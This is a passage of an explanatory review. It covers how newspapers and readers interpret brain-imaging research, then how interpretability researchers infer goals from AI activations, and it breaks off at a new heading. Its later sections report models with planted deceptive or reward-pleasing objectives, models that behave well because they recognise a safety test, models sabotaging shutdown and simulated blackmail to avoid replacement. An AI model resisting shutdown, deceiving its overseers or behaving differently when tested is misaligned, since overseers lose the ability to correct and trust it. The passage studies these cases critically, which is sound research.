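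Even a significant decline would not necessarily have meant that readers had changed, because the kinds of experiment changed too. The large image replications, which found tiny gains, came several years after the small experiments of 2008, and first estimates tend to be too high whether or not public opinion changes. Repeating the same materials at regular intervals would separate these causes. The Göttingen classes came closest to such a test, but they were too small to reveal a slow change.

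Wilson and colleagues suggest that the appeal of reductive text may be changing over time, but they are referring to more basic sciences in general. In an online experiment, Väth and colleagues still found that sentences about the brain had a clear effect on people with little expertise.

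## How the press presents brain research

The experiments described so far used short texts that researchers had written or chosen. Outside the laboratory, journalists decide which brain research to cover and how to describe it. In 2005, Eric Racine, Ofek Bar-Ilan and Judy Illes, who study the ethics of neuroscience, named three patterns in press coverage of fMRI. Neurorealism is treating a phenomenon as real or objective because of a brain scan. Neuroessentialism is treating a person's identity or mind as nothing but their brain. Neuropolicy is using brain research to support a political or policy agenda.

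### The missing step in each pattern

In each pattern, a finding leads to the conclusion only if the reader supplies a further assumption.

| Pattern and press example | Finding | Unstated assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurorealism: stories about fatty food | A brain area is active when people eat fatty food. | A pleasure is more real if a scanner can detect it. | Fatty food really gives pleasure. |
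| Neuroessentialism: "The brain can't lie" (The Guardian, 2003) | Researchers can estimate some of what people think and feel from scans. | The brain is the true person, and researchers read its activity correctly. | Scans reveal what people think, whatever they say. |
| Neuropolicy: an article on childcare (Daily Telegraph, 2008) | A lack of love and stability harms children. | Childcare outside the home means a lack of love and stability. | Mothers harm their children by going out to work. |

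Cliffipedia's *Neurorealism* gives the fatty-food stories as an example of neurorealism from 2005. People already know from eating fatty food that they enjoy it, and a scan adds little to that. Researchers learn which brain activity accompanies pleasure by scanning people who say they are enjoying something, so a scan can't be much better evidence of pleasure than what people say.

Journalists can also use brain activity to explain an experience away. In 2010 the Daily Mail suggested that near-death experiences might come from "an electrical storm in the dying brain" rather than the afterlife. So the press seems to treat brain activity as evidence that the pleasure of fatty food is real but that near-death visions of heaven are not. Presumably every experience, accurate or not, involves brain activity, so finding it doesn't show which experiences to trust.

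*Brain Imaging* (Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes, 2006) quotes an article headlined "The brain can't lie". The headline is misleading because researchers have to interpret the scan, and they can be wrong when they infer what someone thinks from where her brain is active (a reverse inference). The article also mentions scientists who wanted laws to keep brain-scan records out of the wrong hands, but even this criticism assumes that scans could reveal someone's personality and future behaviour.

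Neuroessentialism can also lead to treating the brain and the person as competing explanations. Morris (2011), in *Challenges in Rhetoric of Science and Technology*, cites the headline "Obese Teens May Be Lacking in Brain Size, Not Willpower". If willpower depends on the brain, this is a false choice, because a difference in brain size could be why someone has less willpower. Finding such a difference also would not establish whether it caused the obesity or resulted from it.

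*Neuroscience in the Public Sphere* (O'Connor, Rees and Joffe, 2012) quotes an article on childcare. Its author wrote that more infants than ever were in childcare because more mothers worked, and in the next sentence that neuroscientists warn about a lack of love and stability. Both statements could be true, but they count against working mothers only if childcare is unloving and unstable, which is the point in dispute.

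The Times reported a bolder example of neuropolicy in 2008. Daniel Amen, a psychiatrist who owned a chain of brain-scanning clinics, wanted all US presidential candidates to have their brains scanned. He thought this would help prevent another Hitler, whose behaviour he blamed on "faulty brain wiring". This wiring could not have been observed, because Hitler died more than 40 years before the first fMRI results.

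The proposal would fail even if dangerous leaders did have distinctive brains. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous and that the scan correctly classifies 90% of dangerous candidates and 90% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 candidates, it would probably flag the dangerous one along with about 100 harmless ones, so a flagged candidate would still have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

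### What the content analyses counted

Racine and his co-authors did a content analysis of press coverage of fMRI, which means they collected articles systematically and marked each one for features from a fixed list. They searched a news database for English-language articles from 1991 to June 2004. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant results, 132 articles remained, none from before 1994. Of these, 79 came from general newspapers and magazines and 53 from specialised medical and science publications.

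| Feature | Share of the 132 articles |
|---|---|
| No explanation of how fMRI works | 67% |
| Uncritical tone | 79% |
| At least one scientific or ethical concern | 23% |
| An ethical concern, such as privacy | 7% |

Articles counted as "uncritical" if they raised no concerns, whether their tone was enthusiastic or neutral. A short, accurate report of a sound study would therefore count as uncritical, so the 79% of articles in this category did not necessarily mislead their readers. Only 9% of articles in specialised publications raised a concern, compared with 32% in the general press.

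Ethical concerns appeared in 11% of the general-press articles, while earlier studies had found them in about 40% of press articles on genetics. Racine and colleagues suggest that journalists are more alert to the dangers of genetics because of the history of eugenics, and that funding agencies had paid for far more research on the ethics of genetics.

Some of the coding may be unreliable. The two coders compared their decisions on 25 articles and dropped one feature on which they agreed less than 70% of the time. A 70% cutoff is low for rare features, because two people who each marked a random 10% of articles would agree on 82% of them.

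*Contemporary neuroscience in the media* (Racine, Waldman and colleagues, 2010) extended this work to other technologies, such as EEG (recording the brain's electrical activity through the scalp), and described the same three patterns. O'Connor and her co-authors objected that such searches miss articles that mention "brain scans" or brain research without using technical terms like "fMRI".

"Neuroscience in the Public Sphere" (O'Connor, Rees and Joffe, 2012) examined articles published from 2000 to 2010 in six national UK newspapers, three broadsheets and three tabloids. The researchers searched for articles with "brain" or a word beginning "neurosci" in a prominent place, along with "research". They found 2,931 articles, and the yearly number almost doubled between 2000 and 2006. They coded each article under one or more subjects.

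| Subject | Share of the 2,931 articles |
|---|---|
| Improving or protecting the brain | 43% |
| Mental and neurological disorders | 36% |
| Basic functions, such as memory and sleep | 24% |
| Applied contexts, such as education and law | 14% |
| Parenthood | 14% |
| Sexuality, including differences between men and women | 11% |
| Morality, including antisocial behaviour | 11% |

The largest category had not stood out in the earlier studies of brain technologies. Most articles in this category advised readers to eat certain foods, do puzzles or avoid threats such as drugs and mobile phones, and they rarely mentioned that the evidence for these measures was mixed.

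O'Connor and colleagues also identified three themes across these subjects. One was the brain as a resource that people should keep improving. Another was the brain as a mark of difference between groups, which corresponds closely to neuroessentialism. Journalists wrote of "the teenage brain" or "the criminal brain" as if everyone in the group had the same brain, and the supposed differences tended to match existing stereotypes, such as the idea that women are irrational.

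The third theme, the brain as biological proof, resembles neurorealism but often leads to advice about how people should live. In 2001 the Daily Telegraph used a study of multitasking to challenge the idea that women could combine a career, a family and a social life. The researchers had studied people switching between tasks in a laboratory. Their result is weak evidence about combining a job with a family over many years, and no evidence about women in particular.

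These analyses are good evidence that the patterns occur, but they don't reliably show how often. O'Connor and colleagues counted how many articles covered each topic, not how many contained each theme, and they had too many articles to compare each one with the research behind it. The percentages for fMRI coverage describe its tone and content, not the share of articles that contain neurorealism or neuroessentialism.

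Coverage outside Britain seems similar. The Columbia Journalism Review found all three British themes in the US press, and *Media Reporting of Neuroscience Depends on Timing, Topic and Newspaper Type*, a study of Dutch newspapers, broadly confirmed earlier findings on accuracy and tone. But the British collection ends in 2012, even after O'Connor and Joffe extended it, so it can't show whether coverage has changed since.

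Some of the exaggeration comes from researchers. *Smart Drugs "As Common As Coffee"* describes a study of research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in which the media often accurately reported claims that the researchers had overstated. Some coverage is also critical. *Mapping The Coverage Of Neuroimaging Research* (2010) found that more sensational studies received more coverage but also more criticism from scientists. *Resisting the Revelatory Scanner* (2012) found critical discussion of fMRI in popular media too, and warns against assuming that popular brain images make people think of themselves as just brains.

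### What people take from the coverage

A content analysis of newspapers doesn't show what readers remember or believe, so O'Connor and Joffe (2014), in *Social Representations of Brain Research*, interviewed 48 Londoners with no training in neuroscience or psychology. Half read tabloids and half read broadsheets. The interviewees did not know the topic in advance, and each began by giving the first four ideas that "brain research" brought to mind.

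Most participants (88%) said they found brain research interesting, but 71% stressed that it played no part in their daily lives. More than half (56%) said they rarely or never came across brain research in the media, although the newspapers were printing hundreds of articles about it a year. Another 31% had noticed some coverage but struggled to recall a single story. Many pictured brain research as surgery, or as men in white coats.

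People can absorb an idea and forget where they read it, so these answers may understate the influence of the press. *How the Public Engages With Brain Optimization* (O'Connor and Joffe, 2015) compared the same interviews with an extended collection of 3,630 articles up to 2012. More than four fifths of participants mentioned the main theme in the press, that people can improve or protect their brains by what they do. But only slightly over half of these participants wanted to do so themselves, and very few had tried.

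Newspapers often told parents how to improve their children's brains, but the interviewees were not preoccupied with this. Almost a third of them believed that people use only a small part of their brains, an idea that did not appear in the press articles. They called it something "people say", so some popular beliefs about the brain evidently spread outside newspapers.

*How has neuroscience affected lay understandings of personhood* (O'Connor and Joffe, 2013) reviews other research and reaches a similar conclusion. Teenagers in one study called research on the teenage brain important but boring or irrelevant to them, and explained their behaviour mostly by their relationships with parents, teachers and society. People with a psychiatric diagnosis were more receptive. In a survey of 72 patients with major depression, 92% said they would want a brain scan to diagnose it if possible, and 76%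 thought a scan would help them understand their mental state. Patients often valued brain explanations because they made the illness seem real and nobody's fault.

Even patients combined brain explanations with other kinds. Adults with ADHD also explained their condition in psychological and social terms. Some people with brain tumours thought of the tumour as a disease of "just another organ", separate from themselves, which is almost the reverse of neuroessentialism.

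In Benjamin Libet's famous 1983 experiment, brain activity began before people reported deciding to move. *Media portrayal of a landmark neuroscience experiment on free will*, by Racine, Nguyen and colleagues, found that many media articles presented the experiment as undermining free will while acknowledging problems with its method. But O'Connor and Joffe's review finds little sign that such ideas have weakened everyday belief in responsibility. People still hold someone responsible for an action after reading that it had a neurological cause.

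### Less blame, less hope

Campaigners have often promoted the view that mental illness and addiction are brain diseases, expecting it to reduce stigma. The evidence in O'Connor and Joffe's review only partly supports this expectation. People who attribute mental illness to biology tend to blame the patient less. But studies link biological explanations to seeing patients as more dangerous and unpredictable, and to wanting more distance from them. Some patients who accept a biological explanation are more fatalistic about their recovery.

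Both reactions can follow from the belief that a disorder comes from a fixed fault in the brain. Someone who believes this will conclude that patients didn't choose the disorder, and so will have less reason to blame them, but may also lose hope for them after concluding that they can't change it. Psychologists use the term essentialism for the belief that a group has an unchangeable inner cause of this kind, and neuroessentialism for the version that places the cause in the brain. Readers who know that brains change with experience need not be so pessimistic.

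Some of this evidence comes from surveys, which can't show that the explanation caused the attitude. For example, someone who knows a severely ill person may be more likely both to believe in a biological cause and to expect a poor recovery. However, surveys over time count against the campaigners' hope, because tolerance did not grow as more people accepted biomedical explanations. Biological explanations also seem to improve attitudes to homosexuality more than attitudes to mental illness, race, gender or obesity.

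*Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Racine, Sattler and Escande, 2017) reports an experiment on 2,378 German adults. Some read a neurobiological explanation of addiction, some saw a brain image of its effects, some received both, and a control group received neither. All then rated how much free will people addicted to alcohol or cocaine have. The researchers split the ratings into responsibility and volition (the capacity to choose).

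The one effect of the material reported in the abstract is that participants who received both text and image attributed less volition to people addicted to cocaine. Three kinds of material, two drugs and two measures give twelve comparisons with the control group. If these were independent and the material had no effect, there would still be about a 46% chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level. Participants' characteristics, such as education and self-reported knowledge of neuroscience, mattered more. A single exposure to neuroscience apparently changes little about how people judge addiction, at least in the short term.

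Brain explanations could also affect people who never read them. Schwartz (2021), in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, argues that false ideas about human nature can come true when people act on them, and expects neuroscience to be the next source of such ideas. For example, a teacher who believes a child is bright may give her more attention, so that she learns more. Believing that a child's brain is incapable of mathematics could likewise lead a teacher to give the child less attention, so that the child learns less. This harm is plausible, but the teaching research he cites concerns teachers' expectations, not neuroscience.

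### Why common coverage seems to change so little

O'Connor and colleagues presented their press findings as a real-world counterpart to the 2008 experiments. They cited Weisberg and colleagues' work on sentences about the brain and McCabe and Castel's work on brain images as evidence that irrelevant brain information gives an argument scientific authority. Journalists use neuroscience as if it were persuasive, although in later experiments it barely changed whether people agreed with a claim.

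The contrast makes sense if neuroscience mainly makes a story more satisfying, because newspapers have reason to print stories that readers enjoy, even if the stories don't change anyone's mind. Many of the articles also gave practical advice or covered disorders that readers fear, such as dementia, and these subjects would be popular without the allure of neuroscience.

People may also pay too little attention to the coverage for it to affect them. The interviews support this, but they rely on what participants remembered reading, and the researchers did not check which articles the participants had seen.

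Personal relevance may determine who pays attention to brain research. A quarter of the interviewees said only a brain illness would make them take notice, and patients do use brain explanations more than other people. But patients also hear these explanations from doctors and take medication that acts on the brain, so the comparison can't show that relevance makes newspaper stories more persuasive. An experiment could give the same story about dementia to people with and without an affected relative, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

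Scurich and Shniderman found that people rated brain research on the death penalty and abortion higher when they already agreed with its conclusion. Press stories that repeat stereotypes would therefore appeal mostly to people who already hold them. An experiment that measures average agreement would find little change, even if the stories made some readers more confident in their prejudices.

Repetition is the least tested explanation. The experiments on added neuroscience typically show each text once and ask for a rating immediately, whereas newspaper readers may see hundreds of headlines about "the teenage brain" over many years. Small effects could accumulate, or readers could get used to the stories and stop noticing them. The growing acceptance of biomedical explanations of mental illness is consistent with accumulation, but doctors, patient groups and drug companies also promoted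 these explanations over the same period. To separate these influences, researchers would have to vary what people read over months and measure their beliefs long after the last story.

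## From measurements inside an AI system to claims about its goals

Newspapers have sometimes treated a brain scan as proof of what someone thinks or intends. Interpretability researchers, who explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal activations and weights, can now make similar statements about machines, for example that a model represents deception or recognises that someone is testing it. These statements can be true and informative, but they can leave out the several steps between an active pattern and a goal as easily as the frontal-lobe sentence left out the mechanism.

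### How researchers produce the evidence

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, processes text as numbers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that update them using the earlier text. The vector for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning because "baseball" appeared earlier.

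A model's weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer calculates. Its activations are the numbers the layers produce for a particular text. An fMRI scan is only indirect evidence of neural activity, but anyone with access to a model can read every activation exactly, change it and run the same text again. Working out what the numbers mean is the hard part. A layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers, as long as only a few are in use at a time, so a concept rarely corresponds to a single number. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers.

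To find a direction for a property they already have in mind, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. For example, they record a model's activations on film reviews, train the probe to identify the positive ones, and test it on new reviews. If it classifies them correctly, the activations contain information about whether a review is positive, though the model may not use it.

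Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder to search for patterns without choosing a property first. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of patterns while using only a few at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) typically used 64 times as many patterns as each activation vector had numbers, with 32 active for each token. Researchers call a pattern a feature when they treat it as standing for a concept.

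There are usually far too many patterns to name by hand, so researchers collect the passages in which a pattern is most active and ask another language model to describe what they have in common. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with new passages in which some tokens are marked, and ask whether the pattern would be active on those tokens. A good score means the description predicts when the pattern is active.

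Researchers can then steer the model by changing its activations along a direction while it runs, or ablate the direction by removing its contribution. If the model's output changes as researchers would expect from the label, the direction probably has some of the influence that the label implies. Finally, the researchers describe the experiment in words, and most readers see only that description.

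### Where a goal enters

Suppose a pattern is most active in passages about lying, so a language model labels it "deception". The pattern then becomes active while an AI assistant answers a customer's question. Someone reporting this could make any of five claims, and each needs more support than the one above it.

| Claim | Additional support it needs |
|---|---|
| The pattern is active. | An accurate record of the activations. |
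| The pattern represents deception. | It is active for many kinds of deception but not for honest texts with similar words, and the same method does not find an equally good "deception" pattern in an untrained network. |
| The pattern affects the model's answers. | Removing it changes the answers as the label predicts, and removing other patterns of similar strength does not. |
| The model is deceiving the customer. | The answer is misleading, the model has the correct information, and the pattern contributes to the misleading answer. |
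| The model wants to deceive. | The model misleads people in varied situations and by varied means, and error, role play or obedience to instructions predicts its behaviour less well. |

The label goes beyond the measurement, because it replaces a list of passages with a general concept. Concluding that the model is deceiving someone is a larger step. An assistant has to represent deception to warn a customer about a scam or to summarise a detective novel. Steering can't justify the step from the label to deceiving. If adding the pattern makes a model lie, the pattern can cause lies, but it may have had no effect on the answer to the customer, where nobody added it.

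Treating the active pattern as a sign of deception is a reverse inference. Suppose the pattern is active in 80% of deceptive answers and 8% of honest ones. It is then ten times as likely to be active in a deceptive answer as in an honest one, which is much stronger evidence than the ratio of 2.3 that Poldrack found for Broca's area and language. But if only one answer in 100 is deceptive, about 9% of the answers in which the pattern is active will be deceptive.

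A claim that a model wants something goes even further beyond the measurement, because it concerns what the model would do in other situations. A single recording can't establish this, however precise it is. Researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the supposed goal still predicts what the model does.

### The parallels with brain research

Like the frontal-lobe sentence, interpretability research often locates a behaviour without explaining it. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that many studies treat the location as an explanation. They define a mechanism as the relevant parts, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. A study may find a part of a model that has a causal effect on the behaviour without working out what the part does.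 This is better evidence than the frontal-lobe sentence offers, because researchers have intervened on the part, but it still doesn't describe a mechanism.

Vilas and colleagues discuss research that located components in the middle layers of a GPT model that carried information about facts. This suggested that changing those components would be the way to edit the facts, but later work found that the location did not predict where editing would succeed. Vilas and colleagues think the earlier account may have assigned the wrong function to the components, because nobody had worked out step by step how the model produced its answer. They warn that incomplete accounts of a mechanism can give researchers a false sense of understanding, much as Rhodes and colleagues suggested that irrelevant neuroscience does for lay readers.

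Cognitive neuroscientists had the same trouble with speech. They had long known which brain circuits it involved, but they understood each part's function better only after proposing specific computational steps. Vilas and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers likewise study what a system does and why, the procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. Each of these levels limits what is plausible at the others. For a claim about a goal, researchers would first describe the behaviour the goal is supposed to explain, then propose how the model uses the goal to choose between actions, and only then look for the activations involved.

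Researchers who start from a model's activations and build upwards still have to decide which components, texts and behaviours to study, and someone or something has to interpret the patterns. Vilas and colleagues compare this approach with the effort to map all the brain's connections, which researchers expected to explain cognitive abilities and which critics say promised too much. This is an analogy, so it can't establish how many interpretability findings are wrong. Testing the methods on a system that has nothing to find gives more direct evidence.

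### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the task. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests, so some voxels looked active by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem in a more persistent form. Their equivalent of the salmon is a randomly initialised network, which has the structure of a real model but random weights. It is untrained, so it can't have learned what makes a film review positive. Yet when they trained probes on the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model, the probes classified film reviews better than chance.

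A probe can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles information without destroying all of it. The word "terrible" produces roughly the same scrambled numbers wherever it appears, so the probe can learn that those numbers go with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained model with many random ones instead of with guessing. They run the same analysis on each random network and calculate

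p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a test on 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT classified sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

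BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks, which a larger or harder test might have confirmed. In another experiment, the team predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a different model's activations on their names. The names' initial vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something beyond the initial vectors. If the team had compared the trained model only with guessing, all of the geographical information would have seemed to come from its layers.

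Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty, and their labels make it easier to overlook. Heap and colleagues trained them on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 patterns from each autoencoder and had a language model label and score them. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared.

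In the random networks, the patterns tended to respond to one token or a few, while in the later layers of the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens. A pattern for the token "trick" can have an excellent label because it is easy to predict when it will be active. A pattern for deception is harder to label but would matter more to a claim about goals, and the average score doesn't separate the two kinds of pattern.

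Heap and colleagues don't conclude that features in trained models are artefacts. Random versions of their smaller models scored relatively poorly, and earlier researchers found that label scores did distinguish trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues recommend treating the scores as useful but insufficient, and routinely running the random comparison. This takes little compute, and Méloux and colleagues point out that some controls, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating one layer's activations, require no retraining.

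Even with better controls, several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, a problem the salmon study did not have. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny system in which an input X is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If researchers switch off B, the output still equals X, so A seems to explain everything. If they switch off A instead, B seems to explain everything. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. To find that both components contribute, researchers have to set each one to 0 and to 1 in the intact system.

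Claims about goals can be ambiguous in the same way. "The model wants to survive" and "the model is trying to finish its task" may predict the same behaviour in every situation researchers have tried. To tell them apart, researchers need a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

### Internal evidence about planted objectives

A claim about a model's goal is easiest to check when researchers have trained that goal into the model themselves. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined two such models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The work comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One model had learned to cater to the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The other was disposed to write malicious code.

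They used a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates activations into a list of words. They make a small change to the activations at one layer and calculate how it would affect the model's output, both at that point in the text and later. Averaging this effect over a thousand texts gives a matrix, J, for each layer. For a vector of activations h, the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

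Here J × h estimates how the activations will affect the final layer, norm rescales the result, W is the model's table for converting final vectors into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are those that these activations would make the model more likely to produce, on average across many texts. Averaging separates a general tendency to bring up a concept from what the model is about to write in one particular text.

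The lens produced the words "reward" and "bias" in the model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in the model disposed to write malicious code. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) quotes one case in which signs of deceptive intent appeared as the model began its response, although nothing in the prompt suggested deception.

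This evidence bears on a goal more directly than a word like "deception" in an ordinary model would, because the researchers know what the training was meant to instil and can compare the words with it. The words also fit the objective and not just the topic, since a model writing code has no obvious reason to bring up "secretly". But someone who knows the objective can easily find matching words in a list drawn from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The evidence is much stronger if the same words are absent when an ordinary model reads the same prompts, and if people who don't know the objective can work it out from the list.

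Interventions provide a different kind of support. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in those situations. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared, so the representations had helped to produce the better behaviour.

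They also report that the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a model's safety test, and that removing these representations could reveal harmful behaviour. The model may have behaved well partly because it had recognised the test. But suppressing all the representations that the lens identifies also weakens a model's more complex reasoning, so some bad behaviour after a removal could come from damage. Removing equally strong representations of unrelated words would help to separate these possibilities. Even if the first explanation is right, the experiment would show that the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test, but not what goal, if any, the harmful behaviour served.

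### A label from a theory of consciousness

Gurnee and colleagues call the representations that the lens finds a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness. According to that theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read.

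The researchers' main reason for the label is that these representations do more than influence what the model writes next. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The swap affected several kinds of reasoning but not a routine skill, which is roughly how the theory distinguishes conscious from automatic processing.

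Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and they say that language models lack parts of the theory's architecture, such as separate processors that compete for entry. Even with these qualifications, the term covers more than their measurement, which picks out the directions in a model's activations that make particular words more likely. Other experiments, like the one with Spanish, show that some of these directions also influence reasoning.

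The outside experts Anthropic invited to comment disagree about how much of the label the evidence supports. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, regard the finding as a landmark but list several gaps. In the human brain, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and they did not think the first draft of the paper had established this for the model. Later analyses gave some support, since the model quickly settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous input in its later layers. The model's workspace also seemed too large, with about 25 active words compared with three or four items in human working memory. However, many of the words were facets of the same idea, and the later analyses put the number of ideas at around six. The brain's workspace also depends on loops of activity, while a language model processes each token in a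 single pass from the first layer to the last.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness separate three claims that readers could take the label to make.

| Claim | What it means | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | The model can report some representations and reason with them flexibly. | Strong support |
| Privileged stream | These representations form one unified system. | Signs of it, but not yet convincing |
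| Workspace as the theory describes it | That system also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them. | The paper does not emphasise these features |

Butlin and colleagues' reason for doubting the unified system applies to interpretability more widely. The lens selects directions because they affect the model's output, so researchers should expect these directions to have unusually wide effects inside the model, even if each one works through a separate mechanism. Finding such effects is therefore weak evidence of a single workspace. They also note that the lens is tied to the model's vocabulary. It has separate entries for "Dog" and "DOG", and none for a concept that takes several tokens to spell. Still, they don't object to the label, and they consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in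 language models so far.

The label "global workspace" can imply more about a model's goals than the measurement supports, because a workspace suggests someone using it. If "manipulation" is in the workspace, it sounds as if the model is considering manipulation. Gurnee and colleagues write this way, describing "leverage" and "manipulation" as the model's strategic deliberations and "panic" as an emotional reaction. Their measurement shows that certain activations, on average, make the word "panic" more likely in the current or later text. That could happen because the model is in some state like panic, or because it is reading about someone who is panicking. The word alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and Butlin and colleagues find it unproven that there is a unified system to be in such a state.

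The label also means different things to different readers. Gurnee and colleagues use it to describe a function. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information consists of having it in such a workspace, so they see a clear case of one of their two criteria for machine consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), written for the public, introduces the finding through an analogy with the reader's own brain, which adjusts her posture without her noticing but lets her access a plan to go shopping. The analogy helps explain the difference between accessible and automatic processing, but a reader may also infer from it that the model has an inner life like hers. Whether such descriptions make people attribute more goals to a system is a separate question.

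### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In 2025, closer study weakened a widely discussed claim that some AI models wanted to survive. The claim was one natural interpretation of a Palisade Research report that some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a simulated environment. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they were warned that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown, sometimes even after being instructed to allow it.

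In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and began with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately did as instructed, which is stricter than Palisade's measure of successful sabotage. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Version | Episodes in which the model complied |
|---|---|
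| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the maths task | 100% |

The team had first read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes before it acts. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle. These traces are weaker internal evidence than activations, because they are output, and a model's stated reasons often don't match the computation behind its answers. The team used the traces to form a hypothesis, then tested it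 by changing the instructions.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative. If the model valued its own survival, it should have resisted most when it faced deletion, and it should have resisted after finishing the maths as well as before, but it did neither. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in all 500 episodes of each version. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

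The result doesn't hold for every set of instructions. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and were also less successful in Google DeepMind's environment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, reports that resistance varied greatly between models and depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. The Google DeepMind team does not rule out a mild preference for survival, but concludes that unclear instructions have such a large effect that the environment can't reveal a preference that mild.

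The new explanation still attributes a goal to the model, but the goal is now to finish the maths task the user had given it. A commenter on the team's post argued that this is not very reassuring, because a system that pursues almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown until the task is done. Researchers have long worried about shutdown resistance for this reason, and the clarified instructions may have outweighed it without removing it. One of the investigators replied that a goal taken from the user's instructions is much safer than one that persists across situations, because users can also specify what takes priority.

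The control experiment can't settle this dispute, because its results fit both the team's account and the commenter's. All three models complied with shutdown once they had finished their task, as a model should if it resists only to finish. This counts against a desire to survive for its own sake. Another commenter pointed to earlier experiments by Anthropic in which most models in a simulated company resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, even without an explicit goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the scenario.

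Another commenter proposed a test using activations, which might help here. Researchers could look for a direction associated with avoiding shutdown and check whether it becomes more active in o3 when the instructions tell the model to refuse. But the instructions mention shutdown, so a direction that only tracks the topic would become more active too. To support a claim about a goal, the researchers would need to compare instructions that mention shutdown equally often but ask for different things, run the same search on a randomised network, and check that removing the direction makes the model comply without making it worse at maths.

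## Whether internal evidence makes people attribute more or fewer goals to AI

Most people who hear that a language model "represents deception" will judge its goals from a sentence or two and perhaps a chart, without ever seeing the activations behind the claim. No published experiment seems to have shown people interpretability findings and measured which goals they then attribute to the system. The closest studies varied how a text or video described an AI system, or compared useful explanations of its decisions with empty ones. They measured awareness, mental capacities, trust and satisfaction, so they bear on goals only indirectly.

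### Mere machinery or a measured goal

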